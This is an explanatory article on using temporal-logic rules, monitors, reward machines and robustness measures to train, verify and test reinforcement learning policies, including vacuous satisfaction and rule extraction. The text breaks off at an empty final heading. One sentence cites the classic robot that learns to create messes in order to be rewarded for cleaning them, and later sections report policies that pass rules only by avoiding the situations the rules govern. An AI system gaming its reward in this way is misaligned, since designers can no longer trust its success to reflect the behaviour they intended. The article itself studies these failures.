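# Logical rules for checking and improving reinforcement learning policies, and their cost in task return

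## What is a logical rule for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward measures success at a task, but users often have other requirements that it leaves out. For example, a delivery robot should stop after an alarm, and a car should keep to the speed limit even if the trip takes longer. Researchers write such requirements as logical rules, mostly in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events. A program can check these rules against a record of what the agent did. Engineers also use them to block actions and retrain agents. Following a rule can lower the agent's task reward.

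### Policies, episodes and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. "Markov" refers to the transitions: the chance of each next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever came before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability with which the agent picks each action in each state. One finite run of the policy is an episode, and the rewards along it add up to the return:

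R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Task return counts only the rewards from the agent's original task, excluding any added for following rules.

A total of this kind does not show which behaviour is forbidden. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) uses a Pac-Man game with rewards of 10 for eating a pellet, 200 for eating a ghost while the ghosts are harmless, 500 for finishing the level, −500 for running into a dangerous ghost and −1 for every time step. With γ = 1, two very different 100-step episodes can have the same return. In one, the agent eats 40 pellets and three harmless ghosts, then dies on a dangerous one, for a return of 400 + 600 − 500 − 100 = 400. In the other, it eats 50 pellets, touches no ghost and runs out of time, for a return of 500 − 100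 = 400. The totals don't show which agent hit the dangerous ghost. The −500 is only a penalty, and training favours a policy that accepts it whenever the expected gain is larger.

Positive rewards can also lead to behaviour the designer did not want. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) repeat the standard example of a robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up and may learn to make a mess first. They point out that a policy that maximises a reward need not satisfy the designer's specification, and that it is hard to prove that more reward means better compliance.

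### Facts, traces and temporal operators

Raw states are often long lists of coordinates or pixels, while a rule refers to facts such as "near the cliff". The labelling function L connects the two by mapping each state to the set of facts that are true in it. In the grid world of *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières), an agent walks across a map past cliffs and a treasure, and L labels a cell "safe" if it is not next to a cliff. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) instead labels whole transitions (s, a, s′), so a rule can also refer to the action. Both kinds of labelling turn an episode into a trace, a finite sequence of sets of facts.

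The most common language for rules about such traces is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out in detail in 2013. Its grammar is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ○φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here p is any fact, ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", ○ is "next" and U is "until". The meaning of a formula depends on the step at which one evaluates it. For a trace of n steps, at step i:

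- p is true if the label of step i contains p.
- ¬φ is true if φ is false at step i, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true if both parts are true there.
- ○φ is true if step i is not the last and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true if φ₂ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ₁ is true at every step from i up to j − 1.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. The other operators are abbreviations. ◇φ ("eventually φ") stands for "true until φ", and □φ ("always φ") stands for "not eventually not φ". "If φ then ψ" means, as in ordinary logic, that φ does not hold without ψ.

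Suppose a delivery robot produces this trace:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | none | alarm | hazard | stop | goal |

The rule ◇goal means "eventually goal", and the trace satisfies it because the goal appears at step 5. The rule □¬hazard means "always not hazard", and the trace violates it because a hazard appears at step 3. The rule □(alarm → ◇stop) means "always, if alarm then eventually stop". The alarm sounds only at step 2, and a stop follows at step 4. The if-then statement holds automatically at the other steps because there is no alarm, so the trace satisfies the rule.

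The trace satisfies the rule even though the robot drove into a hazard between the alarm and the stop. A designer who objects to this has to write a stronger rule. "Always, if alarm then next stop" fails on this trace because the alarm is at step 2 and there is no stop at step 3. "Always, if alarm then not hazard until stop" also fails, because the hazard at step 3 comes before the first stop after the alarm, at step 4.

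Some formulas require less on finite traces than their English reading suggests. De Giacomo and Vardi show that "always eventually stop" requires only that the robot stop at the last step, even though it sounds like a requirement to stop repeatedly. At the last step, "eventually stop" is true only if the robot stops at that step, and that stop also makes it true at every earlier step. The alarm rule does not simplify this way because it has an if-then between its "always" and its "eventually".

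### Rules that a prefix can settle

By step 3, the robot's trace has broken the rule "always not hazard", and no later step can change that. The first three steps are therefore a bad prefix, which means that no continuation of them satisfies the rule. In the definition that Lequen and colleagues use, a rule is a safety rule if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. A rule is a co-safety rule if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, which means that every continuation of that prefix also satisfies the rule. A typical example is "eventually goal", which stays satisfied once the robot has reached the goal.

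The alarm rule is neither safe nor co-safe. An episode that ends with an unanswered alarm breaks the rule, but one more step in which the agent stops would satisfy it, so no prefix guarantees a violation. No prefix guarantees satisfaction either, because another alarm can always sound and go unanswered. Lequen and colleagues restrict their method to rules that are safe or co-safe, which excludes the alarm rule as written.

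Adding a deadline can make a rule a safety rule. For example, "always, if alarm then stop now or at the next step" is a safety rule if "next" is weak, meaning that it also counts as true at the last step of a trace. An alarm without a stop, followed by a second step without a stop, is then a bad prefix. With the ordinary "next", the rule would not be a safety rule, because an unanswered alarm at the last step would break it even though a longer episode could still have repaired it.

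### Monitors

A rule is easy to check once the trace is complete. To check it while the agent acts, one turns the formula into a monitor, a finite automaton that reads the trace one step at a time. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction, which gives each state of the automaton one of four verdicts. An accepting state is "currently satisfied" if the automaton can still reach a rejecting state from it, and "permanently satisfied" if it cannot. A rejecting state is "currently violated" if the automaton can still reach an accepting state from it, and "permanently violated" if it cannot.

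For the alarm rule two states are enough. The monitor starts in "calm", which is accepting. It moves to "waiting", which is rejecting, when it reads an alarm without a stop at the same step, and it returns to "calm" when it reads a stop. On the robot's trace it runs as follows:

| Step | Facts | Monitor state after the step | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | calm | currently satisfied |
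| 2 | alarm | waiting | currently violated |
| 3 | hazard | waiting | currently violated |
| 4 | stop | calm | currently satisfied |
| 5 | goal | calm | currently satisfied |

The last verdict becomes final when the episode ends. The robot would have broken the rule if the episode had ended after step 3, or if a second alarm had sounded at step 5, just as the robot reached its goal.

A set of rules can become impossible to satisfy together before any single rule is violated. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ticket booking. One rule, nearly the same in form as the alarm rule, says that after paying, a customer must eventually get a ticket. (The ticket must come at a strictly later step, whereas the robot may stop at the same step as the alarm.) Another rule forbids getting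 a ticket and cancelling in the same booking. Suppose a customer pays, accepts the regulations and cancels. Each rule's own monitor still shows an open verdict, but a monitor for the whole specification immediately reports a permanent violation, because the payment rule requires a ticket and the cancellation now rules one out.

Every LTLf formula has a monitor of this kind, but building it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues test an alternative called progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what remains to be checked, instead of building an automaton. If an alarm sounds and the robot doesn't stop at that step, the formula becomes "eventually stop, and the alarm rule from here on". On formulas without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more of their benchmarks than the automaton method, which timed out on large formulas.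 The automaton method was about twice as fast on the benchmarks that both methods finished.

### Why the agent must observe the monitor

Suppose the robot is in a corridor and the alarm is silent. In one episode no alarm has sounded, while in another an alarm sounded two steps ago and the robot has not yet stopped. The environment state s is the same in both, so a policy of the form π(a | s) gives each action the same probability in both. Stopping would waste time in the first episode, but driving on, then and in every later state, would break the rule in the second. The monitor's state distinguishes the two episodes because it is "calm" in the first and "waiting" in the second.

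The remedy is to let the agent act on pairs (s, u), where u is the state of the monitor. These pairs form a new Markov decision process, the product of environment and monitor. With δ for the monitor's transition function, the product has the transition probabilities

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves as before, and the labels update the monitor. The state now includes all the history relevant to the rule, so standard learning algorithms apply again. A policy's satisfaction probability, the probability that an episode satisfies the rule, becomes the probability that the episode ends with the monitor in an accepting state.

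Adding monitors enlarges the state space. An office map of 12 by 9 cells has 108 positions, and a two-state monitor doubles the number of states to 216. Ten independent rules with two monitor states each can multiply the original 108 by up to 1,024.

### Robustness: by how much a trace keeps a rule

When a rule compares numbers, robustness measures how far a trace is from the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show. It is positive if the trace keeps the rule and negative if the trace breaks it. Li and colleagues define robustness for each operator. The condition f(s) < c has robustness c − f(s), and "not" flips the sign. "And" takes the minimum of the robustness values of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over the steps of the trace, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

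For the rule "speed always at most 10", speeds of 8, 9.5 and 9 leave margins of 2, 0.5 and 1. The robustness of the trace is the minimum margin, 0.5. If the speed peaks at 11, the robustness drops to −1. Li and colleagues give the example of "eventually below 10" with the values 11 and 5. The margins are −1 and 5, and the robustness is the maximum, 5.

Because robustness is the minimum margin over all steps, it doesn't measure how long a rule is broken. Under a speed limit of 10, one step at speed 11 and a hundred steps at speed 11 both score −1. A robustness of exactly zero doesn't show whether the rule holds, because a speed of 10 satisfies "at most 10" and violates "below 10", yet scores zero on both. When "and" joins a speed limit to a minimum distance, robustness is the smaller of the two margins, whether or not a unit of speed matters as much as a unit of distance. Liao notes in *A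 Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* that the toast-placing robot of Li and colleagues needed manual tuning for this reason.

Liao also distinguishes maximizing the probability of satisfying a rule from maximizing expected robustness, two aims that are easy to confuse. Suppose one policy always keeps a margin of 0.1, so its satisfaction probability is 1 and its expected robustness is 0.1. Another policy reaches a margin of 5 in nine episodes out of ten and −1 in the tenth, so its satisfaction probability is 0.9 and its expected robustness is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. The first policy is better for a rule that must not fail, even though its expected robustness is lower.

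Many robotics papers use signal temporal logic for such numerical rules. It is a relative of LTLf for real-valued signals in continuous time, and each of its temporal operators has a time interval, as in "between 0 and 5 seconds, the speed is always at most 10".

### If-then rules on a single state

Some rules are not temporal. Tappler and colleagues use rules that specify one action to take or avoid, based on the features of a single state. One of their Pac-Man rules is "avoid going north if there is a wall to the north". Another is to go north if the nearest pellet is to the north, the second ghost is to the west, and there is no wall to the north or west.

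Such rules have no memory and need no monitor. They are easy to enforce because they specify an action that a program can force or block immediately. "Eventually stop", by contrast, lets the agent choose when to stop. A temporal rule can express the wall rule if the labels include actions: "always not (wall to the north and action north)". Conversely, "if the monitor is waiting, then stop" is a single-step rule on the product state. It is stricter than the alarm rule it came from because the agent can no longer finish a manoeuvre before stopping.

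### Reward machines and runs without an end

A reward machine is an automaton similar to a monitor, but it outputs rewards instead of verdicts. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for their examples, it has a finite set of states, an initial state, some terminal states, a transition function that reads the current facts, and a function that assigns a number to each transition. Their running example is an agent that fetches coffee for an office. The reward machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee machine, then moves to a second state, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent arrives at the office. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward. Arriving at the office without coffee gives 0, so the reward depends on history even though the office looks the same.

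Reward machines can also penalise. Lequen and colleagues draw a three-state machine for the cliff world. An unsafe cell moves the machine from the first state to the second, and a safe cell moves it back. A second unsafe cell in a row moves it to the third state with a reward of −1, and it stays there with no further reward. The corresponding rule is "always not (unsafe and next unsafe)". A designer can turn any LTLf rule into a reward by attaching values to the transitions of its monitor.

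A reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current transition. Adding states gives the machine memory, but only a finite amount, so it cannot count without limit. For example, it cannot base a reward on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a cell.

Some tasks, such as patrolling a building, never end. A Büchi automaton handles these by accepting an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) shows a three-state Büchi automaton for "visit both offices again and again", which returns to its accepting state each time the agent has visited both.

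### When the labels are wrong

All of these devices depend only on labels for information about the world. If the labelling function reports a stop while the robot is still rolling, the monitor moves to "calm" and the rule counts as kept. Hand-written labels on a grid are exact, but sensors and image classifiers make errors, and even good ones mislead when the fact in question is rare.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work out an example on the office map, where 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine. The coffee sensor fires in 99% of the cases where coffee is present and stays silent in 99% of the cases where it is absent. Suppose it fires. By Bayes' rule, the probability that coffee is really there is

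(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About one detection in three is false, because only two cells are occupied and the sensor can report a false detection in any of the many empty ones.

A single false "hazard" label permanently marks a safety rule as violated, and a single false "goal" label permanently marks a co-safety rule as satisfied. If a hazard detector wrongly reports a hazard on 1% of safe steps, independently at each step, a monitor using it would report a violation in about 63% of safe 100-step episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

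Parac and colleagues replace the exact labelling function with a noisy one, which gives each fact a probability at every transition. The agent then keeps a belief over the states of the reward machine instead of tracking a single state. In their experiments, agents that learned their reward machine from noisy labels did about as well as agents with a hand-written one. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. Using probabilities also does not help if a fact is badly chosen. For example, if "safe" means "not next to a cliff", a rule about "safe" does not protect the agent from other dangers.

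### Origins

Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977, and computer scientists used it to specify concurrent programs, many of which are meant to run indefinitely. Researchers began applying it to reinforcement learning in the mid-2010s. Manganaris and colleagues credit Sadigh and colleagues with starting the practice of training policies on the product of an environment and an automaton in 2014. Rewards based on robustness followed in 2016 and reward machines in 2018. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues divide current work on robots into learning policies from specifications and verifying learned policies against them. They find a persistent trade-off in verification, where methods that accept richer temporal rules tend to scale less well and need stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy.

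## How is a trained policy checked against a rule, and what does a pass show?

Testers usually check a trained policy against a rule by finding its satisfaction probability, the chance that an episode satisfies the rule. If they have a small model of the environment with known transition probabilities, a program can compute this number exactly. Otherwise, they estimate it by running the policy for many episodes. A high satisfaction probability can still mislead, because a policy can satisfy a rule without ever reaching the situation the rule covers.

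### Exact computation

The product of environment and monitor leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy makes that choice, each pair (s, u) of environment state and monitor state has fixed probabilities of moving to every other pair. The result is a Markov chain, a random process with no decisions left in it. Let x(s, u) be the probability that an episode now at (s, u) will end with the monitor in an accepting state. If the episode is already over, x is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for a rejecting one. For every other pair,

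x(s, u) = Σ P((s′, u′) | (s, u)) · x(s′, u′),

where the sum runs over all possible next pairs and P is the transition probability under the policy. This gives one equation per pair, and a computer solves them together.

For example, suppose the delivery robot has heard an alarm and has not yet stopped. At each step it stops with probability 0.7, drives on with probability 0.2, and reaches the goal without stopping with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. If no second alarm can sound, the probability x that it stops before the episode ends satisfies x = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2x + 0.1 × 0, so x = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The tester can calculate this without running any episodes.

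Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this for larger models. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses the model checker Storm with COOL-MC, a tool that connects Storm to trained policies. The user supplies a model of the environment and a rule with a probability bound, such as "with probability at least 0.99, no collision until the goal". COOL-MC starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action there, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. Storm then computes the probability on the finished chain, up to a small numerical error. It can also compute the highest probability that any policy could reach, which shows whether a low probability is due to the policy or to the environment.

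One of Gross's experiments shows why a high share of correct actions can't replace this check. A language model wrote the weights of a small policy network, then edited them so that the policy agreed more often with a list of optimal actions. The edits raised agreement to 98.4%, but the few remaining wrong actions made the policy break a safety requirement it had met before.

Researchers can also change a policy and repeat the computation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input feature at a time, such as a single patient measurement, and recomputes the survival probability to measure how much the policy depends on that feature.

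The results are exact only for the model. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, gives a failure probability of 3.55% for one trained policy. That figure has no sampling error, but it applies to real bridges only if the model describes them correctly. Model size also limits the method, because each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. COOL-MC reduces this problem by building only the states that the policy can reach, though there can still be too many of them.

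### Estimating from episodes

Without a usable model, testers run episodes and count violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N. Suppose a policy completes 300 episodes without a violation. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

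If a policy completes 300 test episodes without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below about 1%. A policy that breaks the rule in one of every 200 episodes on average would still pass this test about 22% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends this calculation to any number of violations. With k violations, the 95% bound is the violation rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations would be 5%. A single violation in 300 episodes raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%. To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes, they need 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail. They count an episode as a failure if the agent breaks the safety limit or does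 not achieve its task, because an agent that ended every episode immediately would otherwise appear safe.

The upper bound on a policy's failure rate holds only for the conditions of the test. GS and colleagues tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal. In 10,000 episodes with accurate sensors, the policy failed 2.9% of the time, and it passed because the upper bound of 3.3% was below their limit of 5%. When they added moderate random noise to the robot's observations, the same policy failed in 38.9% of episodes.

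### What average robustness adds

Average robustness shows how wide a policy's safety margin usually is. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) points out that the probability that a policy satisfies a rule gives no information about this margin. If average robustness falls from one version of a policy to the next, testers may notice a problem before the first violation.

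An average can also hide violations. The policy in the earlier example averages 4.4 but breaks the rule in one episode out of ten. Conditional value-at-risk addresses this by averaging over only the worst episodes. That policy scores −1 over its worst tenth of episodes, while the one that always keeps a margin of 0.1 still scores 0.1. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) recommends such measures because two systems can break a rule equally often but differ in how badly they break it.

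A policy can also score well on an if-then rule when the rule's condition never arises. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", and the robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' robustness values. A ship that never comes near another ship therefore scores well on "if another ship is crossing, give way", even if it would not give way when it had to. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing separate scores for the condition and the response.

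### Searching for violations

Dangerous situations may be rare in ordinary episodes, so search-based testing looks for them deliberately. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to agents trained on the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program first plays the level. Whenever Mario dies, it goes back and tries another action, until it finds a way to the end. Along this route it records boundary states, in which Mario can still survive but one wrong action can make death certain. The tester then replays the route up to a boundary state and lets the trained agent take over for 40 steps. The agent fails the test if Mario dies.

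Every agent failed some of these tests after 80,000 training episodes. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of them, and the agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38%. Starting the agents a few steps before or after a boundary state exposed more failures. The tests show where an agent is weak, but the percentages don't estimate how often it dies in normal play, because the search selects difficult situations. Agents with higher rewards usually failed less often (correlation −0.7), but among the agents with little training, the safest one had the lowest reward.

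When a rule has a robustness value, an optimiser can search for situations that minimise it. Müller and colleagues do this for a ship controller and the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. If another vessel stays on a crossing, head-on or overtaking course for long enough, the controlled ship must make a clear change of course and remove the risk of collision, each within a set time. The optimiser controls how the other vessel steers and accelerates. That vessel must obey the rules too, so that any violation is due to the controller. The optimiser first searches for behaviour that creates an encounter, then for behaviour that lowers the robustness of the controller's response.

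The table shows how a controller with ordinary training did on two sets of 10,000 scenarios, averaged over ten training runs:

| Scenarios | With an encounter | Rule kept, all scenarios | Rule kept, encounters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.0% | 95.7% | 78.3% |
| Found by search | 66.1% | 57.6% | 35.9% |

The 95.7% is high mainly because about four in five random scenarios contained no encounter. The search generated its scenarios against other controllers while they were being trained, so the lower figures do not come from an attack tailored to this controller.

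Simulation often takes up most of the computing time in a search. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict which scenarios are likely to fail, and runs only those in the simulator. A search can also waste effort by finding the same failure many times. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, search for scenarios that are both likely to fail and different from one another. Compared with an earlier tool that looked only for likely failures, they found up to 83% more distinct failures for a self-driving car and up to 40% more for a parking agent.

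A search that finds nothing does not prove that a policy is safe. Manganaris and colleagues note that the method is effective at finding faults but offers no guarantee. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) get closer to a guarantee by using a model of the environment. They rank states by how much the agent's decision there affects safety, test the policy in the highest-ranked states, and compute an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of its safety. Any guarantee from the pessimistic estimate is proven for the whole state space, although they test the policy in only part of it.

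### The same pass for two different reasons

The random ship scenarios without an encounter are cases of vacuous satisfaction, in which an agent keeps a rule only because the situation it governs never arose. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, examines how to detect and explain such cases. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Bacchiani labels one optional cell "act" and another "reset", and uses the rule

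φ = ◇goal ∧ □¬hole ∧ □(act → ◇reset).

In words, the agent must reach the goal, avoid holes and, if it ever visits act, eventually visit reset. Two paths of eight moves each satisfy the rule:

| | Path through act | Path around act |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal and avoids holes | yes | yes |
| Visits act | yes | no |
| Visits reset after act | yes | not required |
| Satisfies φ | yes | yes |
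| Would satisfy φ if reset were impossible | no | yes |

Both paths have the same return and a satisfaction probability of 1, so a report with only those numbers would not distinguish them. But only the first path shows that the agent visits reset when it has to.

The strengthening test, in the last row of the table, replaces one part of the rule with a constant that makes the whole rule harder to satisfy. For "reset", that constant is "false". Since "eventually false" can never hold, the clause "always, if act then eventually reset" becomes "always not act". If a successful trace still satisfies the strengthened rule, the reset requirement made no difference on that trace. For a fact in the "if" part of a clause, such as "act", the constant is "true", which makes the obligation apply at every step.

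The conditional vacuity score of a policy π for a part ψ of the rule is the share of its successful traces on which ψ made no difference:

V(π) = 1 − Pr[the trace breaks the strengthened rule | the trace satisfies φ].

Suppose a policy satisfies φ in 80 of 100 episodes and avoids act in 60 of those 80. Its score for the reset requirement is 60/80 = 0.75. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the rule, and it is uninformative for some parts of the rule. For example, replacing "goal" with "false" in "eventually goal" makes the rule impossible to satisfy, so the score for "goal" is 0 for every policy that ever satisfies the original rule. Bacchiani treats such cases only as sanity checks.

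Vacuity also affects how much a tester can conclude from sampling. If only 21% of episodes contain an encounter, as in the random ship scenarios, 300 episodes without a violation contain about 63 encounters. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is then about 4.6% per encounter, compared with 1% per episode. If no encounter occurs in the 300 episodes, the sample gives no bound on the violation rate per encounter.

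### Was the clause avoidable?

A vacuity score of 1 may mean that the agent chose to avoid the situation or that the environment kept the agent from reaching it. If a wall surrounded act, every agent would score 1 on the reset clause. Bacchiani computes an environmental floor, which is the lowest vacuity score among policies that satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability η. In small environments, one can find the floor exactly by listing the possible action plans or by solving a series of linear programs. Subtracting the floor from a policy's score gives the vacuity that the environment did not force.

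Another comparison is with policies that do equally well. For each trained policy, Bacchiani collects the other trained policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose task return differs by at most 5% of the range between the highest and lowest returns. The excess vacuity is

G(π) = V(π) − average V of the other matched policies.

If a policy scores 1 and its matched policies average 0.6, its excess is 0.4. This comparison can show whether one training method produces more vacuous policies than another, even when all of them have the same satisfaction and return.

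Bacchiani uses these measurements to sort results into six regimes:

| Regime | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in vacuity, and the training reward helps to explain the difference. |
| Invariance | The clause has the same role whatever the training reward, because of the map, the physics or the task. |
| Attenuation | Policies differ in vacuity, but the training reward does not explain the difference. |
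| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the highest task return is not the one that keeps the rule most often, so there are no equally successful policies to compare. |
| Learnability or stability split | A policy that keeps the rule exists, but some training rewards fail to find it reliably or need many more episodes. |
| Specification-ablation hazard | Changing the clause and retraining would not be a valid test of its influence. |

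A pass rate alone does not distinguish a trade-off from a difference in learnability. The Safe Interruptibility and Water Tank tasks show a trade-off, while two other grid tasks show a difference in learnability because training succeeds on them only with shaped reward.

### FrozenLake, Taxi and OfficeWorld

On FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained agents with three different rewards, using 50 random seeds for each. One group received only the task reward. Another received a sparse acceptance reward, which pays only at the end of the episode and only if the agent kept the rule. The third received a shaped reward, which also pays at each step for progress towards acceptance by the monitor. All three groups reached the same task return, and the environmental floor for the reset clause was 0, so nothing forced an agent to avoid act. The excess vacuity still differed:

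| Training reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

With sparse acceptance, 44 of the 50 policies had a positive excess, meaning they left the reset clause unused more than their matched policies did. With shaped reward, agents tended to use it more. With task reward alone, the interval includes zero. Bacchiani also reran the experiment with larger and smaller rewards, different learning settings and a second learning algorithm. However, FrozenLake is the only environment in the study with a matched excess, so it is too early to say that sparse rewards generally produce vacuous policies.

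Avoiding the cell is not a mistake in itself, since the rule allows it, but it leaves the tester with no evidence of what the agent would do if something pushed it there. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the condition to occur, and preferring the policy that exercises the clause or retraining towards it.

In Taxi, an agent picks up and drops off a passenger, and a clause requires it to visit a maintenance location after a maintenance warning. Under all three rewards, every trained agent avoided the warning, so the clause never applied and passed vacuously. Bacchiani classes this as invariance. There is less evidence here than for FrozenLake, with only five seeds per reward. OfficeWorld, the coffee-delivery map, gave the same result for a clause against stepping on decorations. Agents lose nothing by going around the decorations, and they did so whatever their training reward.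 A designer therefore has no reason to credit the rule-based reward for that behaviour.

In another OfficeWorld experiment, the agent can collect coffee and mail in either order. The audit covered both orders in each of 150 trained policies, for a total of 300 cases. All policies satisfied the rule with probability 1 and had the same return. Each order was unused in about half of the cases, but the intervals for all three training rewards included zero. This is a case of attenuation, because the policies differed but the choice of reward did not explain the difference.

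### Why weakening a clause and retraining can mislead

Weakening a clause, training again and comparing the two policies may not show whether the clause influenced training. In FrozenLake, replacing "reset" with "true" removes the third clause, because "eventually true" always holds, and leaves the rule "reach the goal and avoid holes". Both eight-move paths satisfy both versions of the rule, so training with either version can produce either path. If the two training runs end on different paths, the difference may be due to chance.

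Bacchiani proves this in general. Suppose every trace that satisfies a strong rule also satisfies a weak one. Then any policy π that satisfies the strong rule with probability 1 also satisfies the weak rule with probability 1. A sparse acceptance reward is highest when the satisfaction probability is 1, so π is optimal for both rules.

The same holds for the shaped reward in the study. At each step it adds the change in a potential Φ, a number that measures progress towards acceptance. Over an episode of H steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

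Σ [Φ(t + 1, sₜ₊₁) − Φ(t, sₜ)] = Φ(H, s_H) − Φ(0, s₀).

The starting term does not depend on the policy. The final term has one value if the monitor accepts and a lower value if it rejects. The expected total is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the satisfaction probability, so the same policies are optimal as with the sparse reward. This means π is optimal for both rules here too.

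The sparse and shaped rewards on FrozenLake therefore have the same optimal policies. Excess vacuity differs between them because training tends to reach different optimal policies under each reward. The theorem does not cover other kinds of shaping, whose terms may not cancel. It also requires that some policy satisfy the strong rule with certainty, and there may be no such policy in an environment with enough randomness.

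### Testing influence properly

Some weakened rules are unsuitable for the experiment even before the theorem is considered. Bacchiani's screen rejects a change if the new formula is always true or always false, if the change makes no difference in the given environment, or if changing another part of the rule would give the same formula. The reset clause has the last problem because replacing "reset" with "true" removes the clause, and so does replacing "act" with "false". Retraining therefore could not show which of the two facts mattered.

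To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications: 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a project on training agents to follow many different temporal rules, and 24 reward machine tasks. They contain 4,526 clause occurrences, counting each place where a part appears in a formula. Only 631, about 14%, passed the checks that need only the formula, and the theorem could still apply to those. For 3,482 occurrences, the weakened formula matched that of another occurrence, and 1,297 were parts that the rule cannot do without; some had both problems. Bacchiani trained no agents for this audit, so it shows that the experiment would often be invalid, but not whether the clauses influenced any policy.

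A valid experiment needs two rules that the same policy cannot satisfy. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on FrozenLake to reach the goal after visiting `act` and another 50 to reach it without visiting `act`. Both objectives allow the same task return, and neither implies the other. Every agent learned its own objective. Bacchiani then compared how often the two groups visited each state, using squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The result was 0.618, far above the 0.026 that differences between random seeds would explain (p = 0.0005).

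This confirms that the measurement can detect an influence on training. It is an easy case, though, because one group had to visit a cell that the other had to avoid. It doesn't show how much an ordinary clause influences training when it is one of several in a specification.

The audit's environments are all small and finite, so Bacchiani could compute satisfaction probabilities, floors and optimal policies exactly. In a larger environment, testers can still run a monitor on sampled traces to estimate the satisfaction probability and the vacuity score with confidence intervals. The environmental floor is harder to estimate because it depends on every policy that follows the rule often enough, including policies that nobody has trained. Testers would have to approximate it, which would make the sorting into regimes uncertain too.

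## Can rules extracted from a policy reveal its weaknesses and improve it?

Testing a policy against a rule usually requires someone to write the rule first, but Tappler and colleagues extract rules from the trained policy. Their method, LEGIBLE, finds if-then rules that describe what the policy does, extends them to similar situations, and makes the policy follow the extended rules. If the return rises, the policy was making poor decisions in some of those situations. On eleven games and driving tasks, these rules raised the average return by 10% to 303%. LEGIBLE evaluates rules only by return, so it finds decisions that lose reward but does not check whether the agent meets any other requirement.

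### Mining rules from a policy

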